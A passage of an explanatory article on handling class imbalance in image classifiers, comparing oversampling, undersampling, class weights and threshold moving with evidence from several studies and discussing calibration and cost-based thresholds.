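| MCC | 0.44 | 0.54 |

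The new network is less accurate than a program that always answers "common". But if missing a rare image is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the total penalty falls from 63 to 30. It falls whenever a miss is more than 1.75 times as bad as a false alarm.

The two tables don't show whether the network has become better at recognising rare images or just more likely to label images "rare". Suppose the 110 test images are sorted by the old network's probability for "rare", and the top 7 contain four rare images and the next 11 contain four more. Lowering the decision threshold until 18 images are labelled "rare" would then produce the second matrix exactly, without retraining.

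### Four ways to make a rare class count

Suppose the training set has 500 common images and 50 rare ones, an imbalance ratio of 10. Oversampling repeats each rare image ten times per epoch. Undersampling discards 450 of the common images, chosen at random. Class weights leave the images alone and multiply each image's loss by a number that depends on its class:

loss = (1/n) × Σ w × (−ln p),

where the sum runs over the n training images, p is the probability that the network gives to an image's correct class, and w is the weight of that class. The usual choice is n divided by the number of classes times the size of the class, which here gives 0.55 for common images and 5.5 for rare ones.

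*Decoupling Detection and Classification to Improve Morphological Phenotype Analysis*, a paper on classifying red blood cells in microscope images, compares this formula with two milder ones. With 500 images in a common class and 50 in a rare one, the usual formula makes each rare image count 10 times as much as a common one. Taking the square root of the weights reduces that ratio to 3.2. The other formula discounts additional images in large classes, but its ratio is still 9.8, so on a small collection it is nearly the same as the usual one.

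Class weights and oversampling are closely related, since ten copies of an image add as much to the loss as one copy with a weight of 10. *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as equivalent. In practice they differ a little, because a batch of 64 images contains about six rare images when using class weights and about 32 when oversampling.

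The fourth method, threshold moving, adjusts the classifier's predictions and leaves training unchanged. The simplest version divides each class's predicted probability by that class's share of the training set and picks the class with the largest result. With 500 images of a common class and 50 of a rare one, it predicts the rare class whenever that class's probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

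In an ideal case all four methods would do the same thing. Suppose a network trained on the unbalanced images learned the true probability p that an image is rare. Trained with rare images counting R times as much, it would learn q instead, where

q/(1 − q) = R × p/(1 − p).

With R = 10, q passes 50% when p passes 9%, so the balanced network with a 50% threshold and the unbalanced one with a 9% threshold would label every image identically. Balancing can improve recognition only to the extent that real training falls short of this ideal. With a few hundred pictures it falls well short, so we need experiments to find out whether balancing helps.

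### The case for oversampling

*A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (Buda, Maki and Mazurowski, 2018) is the best-known evidence in favour of balancing. The researchers removed images from some classes of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to create imbalance, trained networks from scratch with and without balancing, and tested them on equal numbers of images from every class. Their main measure was AUROC averaged over the classes. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so an increase is a sign of better recognition.

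The study trained 22,500 networks on MNIST, with imbalance ratios up to 5,000, and 640 networks on CIFAR-10, with ratios up to 50. Oversampling gave the best AUROC in almost all settings and was never much worse than leaving the classes imbalanced. Undersampling was often worse than leaving them imbalanced, and helped only when most of the classes were rare. On MNIST, partial oversampling was always worse than full oversampling.

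The ImageNet results were less favourable. These are the average AUROCs on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row averages three runs:

| Rare classes out of 1,000 | Imbalance ratio | No balancing | Oversampling | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| 800 | 50 | 96.3 | 95.1 | 95.0 |
| 900 | 100 | 90.4 | 88.3 | 85.4 |

Buda and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise, since the three undersampling runs in the last row differed by more than four points. The oversampling runs were within 0.3 points of each other, and each scored about two points below the unbalanced network. So oversampling probably did some harm at high imbalance on a hard task.

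Training on CIFAR-10 sometimes got stuck, so eight networks were trained for each method and dataset, two at each of four learning rates, and only the one with the best test score was kept. This makes all the CIFAR-10 scores somewhat too high. It may also favour whichever method varies most from run to run, because its worse runs are discarded.

Researchers had long worried that repeating a few images would make a classifier overfit them, and *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026) still lists this as a risk of showing every class equally often. In the example, 50 epochs with oversampling would show each rare image 500 times. Buda and colleagues found that, with oversampling, the gap between training and test accuracy did not grow during training on any of the three collections. This is weak evidence that the repetition did no damage, but the AUROC also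 usually improved on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is better evidence for those two collections.

Oversampling may have helped mostly by giving the network enough training on the rare class. Each MNIST network trained for 10,000 steps with 64 images per step, however many images were left in the training set. With one rare class and an imbalance ratio of 5,000, that class had a single image, which the unbalanced network processed about 14 times.

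### Why weights fade once every image is fitted

If a classifier can't get every training image right, a larger weight on the rare class shifts errors from rare images to common ones, but a network that reaches 100% training accuracy has no training errors to shift.

The loss can still fall, however, so weights might still matter. A small example shows what happens. A classifier sees one number per image. Ten common training images have the value 0 and one rare image has the value 1. The classifier answers "rare" for any value above a boundary b, and its score is s × (value − b), so a larger s means more confidence. With exponential loss, which is almost the same as cross-entropy for images that the classifier gets right with confidence, and a weight of w on the rare image, the total loss is

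10e^(−sb) + we^(−s(1 − b)).

For a given s, this is smallest at

b = 1/2 + ln(10/w)/(2s).

| Confidence s | Boundary, w = 1 | Boundary, w = 10 | Boundary, w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At low confidence, the unweighted boundary lies close to the rare image, so the classifier would mislabel a new rare image with a value of 0.7. A weight of 10 corrects this. But once all eleven images are on the right side of the boundary, a larger s always lowers the loss, so training keeps raising s, and the boundary moves to the midpoint whatever the weight.

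In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved the general version for linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, training tends towards the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest images on either side, and the weights affect only how fast it gets there. Progress is slow, as their bound on the remaining difference from that boundary shrinks as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. If no straight boundary separates the classes, some errors are unavoidable, and the weights change the final boundary.

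### Cats against dogs with extreme weights

Image networks aren't linear, so Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the same thing happens in them. They trained a convolutional network on 5,000 cat images and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs, repeated each setting with nine seeds, and counted how many test images each network labelled "dog".

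Early in training, the weights had a large effect on the share of images classified as dogs. By the end, that share had no clear relation to the weights, and all of the networks had test accuracy between 80% and 85%. To see whether the networks also agreed on individual images, Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of the nine seeds at each of the 17 weightings. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on a test image's label, while 78% of the seeds within one weighting agreed. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because majority votes vary less than single networks, but they suggest that changing the weights altered the labels no more than changing the seed.

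With errors added to 5% of the training labels, the network could still fit them all, and the effect of the weighting still faded.

L2 regularisation, a close relative of weight decay, restored some of the effect of class weights. This may be because a penalty on large weights stops s from growing. In the small example, if s stays near 5, the boundary stays where the class weights put it. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 did not restore the effect. Byrd and Lipton expected this because dropout doesn't penalise large weights. A residual network with batch normalisation also kept some of the effect after 1,000 epochs but lost it when they removed the batch normalisation, and they could not explain why.

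If the effect of class weights depends on how much weight decay a network has, someone who sets a weight of 10 doesn't know whether the network will behave as if the weight were 10, 3 or 1. Buda and colleagues used weight decay in all of their networks, which may be another reason balancing helped in their experiments.

The effect of class weights also fades slowly. Byrd and Lipton found that the networks' behaviour began to converge long after they had reached perfect training accuracy. A language model that people normally fine-tune for three or four epochs needed more than 100 before the effect of the more extreme weights settled. Class weights may therefore still strongly affect a classifier that has just reached 99% training accuracy after 50 epochs.

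### Weights on a truly unbalanced set

In those experiments the classes were equal in size, and only the weights differed. Byrd and Lipton also unbalanced the training set by removing images from one class, and gave that class a larger weight to compensate. The networks still labelled too many test images as the larger class.

In linear theory, the effect of class imbalance should fade just as the effect of class weights does, since only the images nearest the boundary matter. It probably persisted because removing images also removes some of those nearest the boundary. A network trained on 300 dog images gets fewer unusual dogs than one trained on 5,000, so it learns less about how far the class extends, and weighting or repeating the 300 images doesn't add the missing ones.

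This may also be why undersampling behaves differently from weighting. Undersampling removes common images, which changes the boundary, and the effect persists through long training. Byrd and Lipton suggest it as an alternative when the training set is large enough. But on a small collection, reducing 500 common images to 50 discards more than 80% of the training set, and Buda and colleagues' results show that this can hurt performance.

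Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with 500 epochs, three seeds and weights up to 128:1. When the classes were equal in size, the effect of the weights again disappeared, at around epoch 230, and L2 regularisation again restored part of it while dropout did not. On training sets with ratios of 4:1 to 16:1, the weights made no difference to how the networks divided the test images, with or without L2 regularisation. Vo suspects that the varying number of training images may be responsible and asks for more experiments. Until someone runs them, adding L2 regularisation is not a dependable way to make class weights correct an imbalance.

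### Rare classes learned sooner

Class weights change the order in which a network learns. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small convolutional network on four MNIST digit classes, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. They computed the confusion matrix for the training images throughout training, once with ordinary loss and once with weights inversely proportional to class size.

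| What the network has learned | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| To tell the two common digits apart | by step 40 | by step 70 |
| To tell common digits from rare ones | by step 150 | by step 70 |
| To tell the two rare digits apart | by step 183 | by step 70 |

With batches of 64, training completes about 20 passes through the 220 images by step 70 and about 50 by step 183. Both networks eventually fit all the training images, so class weighting has no visible effect on the final training confusion matrix.

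To explain the order, Zhao and Thrampoulidis analysed a simplified model in which the network can place each training image anywhere. In this model, the time needed to learn a distinction depends on how many images bear on it. With an imbalance ratio of R, the last distinction takes √R times as long as the first, which is 3.2 times for R = 10 and 10 times for R = 100. Weights based on the square root of class size reduce these factors to 1.13 and 1.29. In the real network the factor was about 4.6 (183 steps against 40), so the model reproduces the pattern but not the exact timing.

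Class weighting matters if training stops early. An unweighted network stopped at step 70 would have learned the common digits but not the rare ones, and its training accuracy could still be as high as 200/220, or 91%. A weighted network stopped at the same step would already have learned all four digits. If both train until they fit every training example, the weights should make little difference, at least without weight decay.

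The stopping rule can also work against the rare class. If a validation set has 100 common and 10 rare images, and the average loss rises by 0.05 on the common ones and falls by 0.3 on the rare ones, the overall loss rises by about 0.02. A rule based on the overall loss would then stop training even though the network is still improving on the rare class. Using the average of the two class losses avoids this, though that average will be noisy with only ten rare images.

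The experiment is small, and the learning speed depends on which digits are rare. When 0 and 1 were rare, the weighted network classified them correctly from the start. It took longer with 2 and 3, probably because they are harder to tell apart. Weighting sped up learning of the rare classes in every combination the authors tried. They also report that the weighted network's accuracy on rare test digits improved much earlier, but their theory doesn't cover test images.

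### Better recognition or a lower threshold

The most direct test is to compare the two networks' recall at the same number of false alarms. In the 110-image example, the balanced network makes 10 false alarms, so the unbalanced network's threshold can be lowered until it also makes 10. If the unbalanced network then finds eight rare images, as the balanced one does, balancing only moved the threshold. If it finds five, balancing improved recognition, and if it finds nine, balancing made recognition worse.

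The threshold has to be chosen on validation images. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026), a study of 45 classification tasks, notes that the scikit-learn documentation warns against choosing it on the training data. This warning is especially relevant to a network with 100% training accuracy, because its training probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1. Any threshold in a wide range then gives a perfect training score, so that score doesn't show which threshold will work best on new images.

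Comparing AUROCs is another way to tell, since moving the threshold doesn't affect them, but it requires the networks' scores. The first confusion matrix only narrows the AUROC to between 0.39 and 0.98, and the second to between 0.72 and 0.98.

Mustapha and colleagues did not run this test, but on their 30 tabular datasets, random oversampling generally raised recall for the rare class, and this gain came mostly with lower recall for the common class. Their oversampled networks stopped training after ten epochs without improvement, while the others trained for at least 250 epochs, so some of the change may come from the shorter training. Many of the datasets are also tiny, one with only seven rare examples, so the result for any single dataset is weak evidence.

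Comparisons that do include moving the decision threshold tend to favour it. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* treats the broad usefulness of threshold tuning as settled, citing an earlier comparison across several datasets that found it more consistently effective than class weights or synthetic oversampling. Most of this evidence comes from tabular data, where classifiers differ from image networks in ways that matter here. For instance, they often can't fit every training example, so the effect of class weights doesn't fade.

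### Synthetic rare examples

SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, was an attempt to do better than copying. It picks a rare example, finds one of its five nearest neighbours in the same class, and creates a new example at a random point on the line between them:

new = a + λ(b − a), with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

SMOTE creates new examples by interpolating between existing ones, which gives plausible intermediate values for a table of measurements. Interpolating the pixels of two fox photographs overlays one photograph on the other, so researchers who adapt SMOTE to images usually interpolate the features inside a network instead.

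Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, reviewed 76 papers on the method and ran their own benchmark on tabular data. They compared SMOTE with no resampling, counting how often SMOTE won across combinations of dataset and classifier:

| Measure | Share of comparisons won by SMOTE |
|---|---|
| G-mean (the square root of the product of the two recalls) | 83.5% |
| AUROC | 49.7% |
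| Area under the precision-recall curve | 34.3% |

Of the three measures, only G-mean depends on the threshold. A method that only moved the threshold would produce this pattern, winning often on G-mean and no more than half the time on the other two. When the benchmark tuned a threshold for the two strongest conventional classifiers, without resampling, they beat SMOTE on G-mean too, by a median of about 0.04.

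Some evidence suggests that balancing does improve the classifier. Intharah and colleagues describe an independent benchmark of 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets, where SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees and from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines. Those are weaker classifiers, and later studies with stronger ones found little or no gain. Buda's networks may have resembled the weaker classifiers, since the networks trained on unbalanced data sometimes had too little training on the rare images.

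Lyu and colleagues show that synthetic examples can also give a classifier a slightly wrong picture of the rare class if they differ systematically from real ones. To correct for this, they measure the same distortion on the common class, which has enough real examples to compare with synthetic ones, and adjust the rare class's loss accordingly. The correction helps most when the distortion is large.

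Intharah and colleagues limit their conclusions to tabular data and say the evidence on images is of a different kind. They also estimate that 37% of published applications resample the whole dataset before splitting it, which leaks information into the held-out data and inflates the scores.

### What balancing does to the probabilities

Balanced training changes what a network's probabilities mean. By the formula given earlier, an ideal network trained with R = 10 gives q = 53% to an image with a true 10% chance of belonging to the rare class. A doctor who reads that as "more likely than not" would greatly overestimate the risk, even if the network ranks patients perfectly.

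The evidence that oversampling harms calibration is strong, though again mostly from tabular data. Intharah and colleagues reviewed medical studies comparing models trained with and without oversampling. Of the 14 that measured calibration, 9 found it worse after oversampling, 4 found no harm and 1 found mixed effects. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), which tested combinations of decision trees on five datasets with imbalance ratios from 1.9 to 70, reports that calibration worsened steadily as oversampling increased. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, notes that moving the threshold of a well-calibrated model can often achieve the same gain in recall.

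*Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) compared class-balancing methods on sensor data from a space launcher. Several classified about equally well, but all except threshold moving, which doesn't change the predicted probabilities, made those probabilities worse.

If the imbalance ratio is known, the formula can be reversed:

p = q/(q + R(1 − q)).

This turns the 53% back into 10%. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* found that this kind of correction repairs undersampling but not SMOTE, because synthetic examples also change what the rare class looks like. If the effect of the class weights has partly faded in an image network, dividing out the full factor of ten would make the probabilities too low. Fitting a correction on validation images is safer than relying on the formula.

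A network trained without class balancing isn't automatically well calibrated either. Guo and colleagues showed that networks that fit their training images become overconfident. Intharah and colleagues cite a comparison in which image networks trained on unbalanced classes were more overconfident than those trained on balanced ones, even after a second training stage had rebalanced them. The fixed 9% threshold is therefore a poor choice for a network whose probabilities are all close to 0 or 1. A threshold tuned on validation images can work with miscalibrated probabilities if the network ranks images sensibly, but it will be imprecise with ten validation images from the rare class.

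### Balancing only the last layer

Balancing classes throughout training may change both the features the network learns and where its final layer draws the boundary between classes. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) separates these effects by training normally, then freezing the features and retraining only the final layer on balanced classes, so any gain from retraining must come from the boundary. Intharah and colleagues report that the study that popularized this approach found features learned without balancing to be at least as good, which fits the view that balancing mainly changes the decision boundary.

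Class weights can also keep their effect when the final layer is retrained on held-out images, as Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) did in *Thumb on the Scale*. The layer often can't separate these images perfectly, so the weights can still shift errors between classes. This wouldn't work with the original training images, because the network already fits them all.

They found that the usual weight is too small when there are few retraining images. In their simplified model, the weight that gives both classes the same error is

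R + (R − 1) × δ/(2π − δ),

where π is the rare class's share of the images and δ is the number of useful features divided by the number of retraining images. In their experiment with CIFAR-10 trucks and airplanes, about two features carried nearly all the information. With R = 10 and two features, the formula gives a weight of 11.3 for 90 retraining images and 21 for 20 images. With 11 images or fewer, no weight can equalise the errors.

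On real photographs, the larger weights came close to the best ones, and on small retraining sets they gave a better result for the worse-off class than the usual ratio did. In theory, weighting also beat undersampling, and its advantage grew as images became scarcer. But if one image in eleven is from the rare class, a set of 20 contains only one or two rare images, so the results varied a lot from sample to sample. Holding out images for retraining also leaves fewer for the first stage, which matters in a collection of a few hundred.

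### When balancing is the right choice

A classifier should favour the rare class more than its training data alone would justify in two situations. The first is when missing a rare image is worse than a false alarm. If a miss is c times as bad and the probabilities are accurate, the classifier should predict "rare" whenever its probability exceeds 1/(1 + c) to minimise expected harm. For c = 10 the threshold is 9%, the same as full balancing gives for an imbalance ratio of 10. Full balancing therefore amounts to setting c equal to the imbalance ratio. That could be right by coincidence, but the number of fox photographs in a dataset has nothing to do with how bad it is to miss a fox. If a miss is only three times as bad, the threshold should be 25%.

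The second situation is when the classes will appear in different proportions in use than in training. Suppose the training collection has ten pets for every fox because foxes are hard to photograph, but the classifier will sort pictures from a wildlife camera where half of the animals are foxes. The balanced network in the example, with recalls of 90% for pets and 80% for foxes, would get 85% of those pictures right, and the unbalanced one 68.5%. The advantage reverses if foxes are even rarer in use than in training. With 1,000 pets for every 10 foxes, only 8 of the balanced network's 108 "fox" labels would be correct (7%), compared with 12% for the unbalanced network.

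Both adjustments fit into one number. The rare class should count for

c × (odds of the rare class in use) / (odds of the rare class in training)

times as much as the common one. If a miss is three times as bad, foxes are a third of the pictures in use (odds of 0.5) and the training odds are 0.1, the factor is 3 × 0.5/0.1 = 15, and the threshold for an unbalanced network with accurate probabilities is 1/16, or about 6%.

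That factor can go into the class weights or into the threshold. In the weights, its effect can fade as training continues. When Byrd and Lipton weighted the loss to match test images with different class proportions, the weights helped early on, but the benefit wore off over the epochs. A factor in the threshold avoids this problem and is easy to change if the misclassification costs or class proportions turn out differently. It works only if the network has learned something about the rare class. If it hasn't, weights or oversampling combined with early stopping are worth trying and comparing with the unbalanced network at its tuned threshold.
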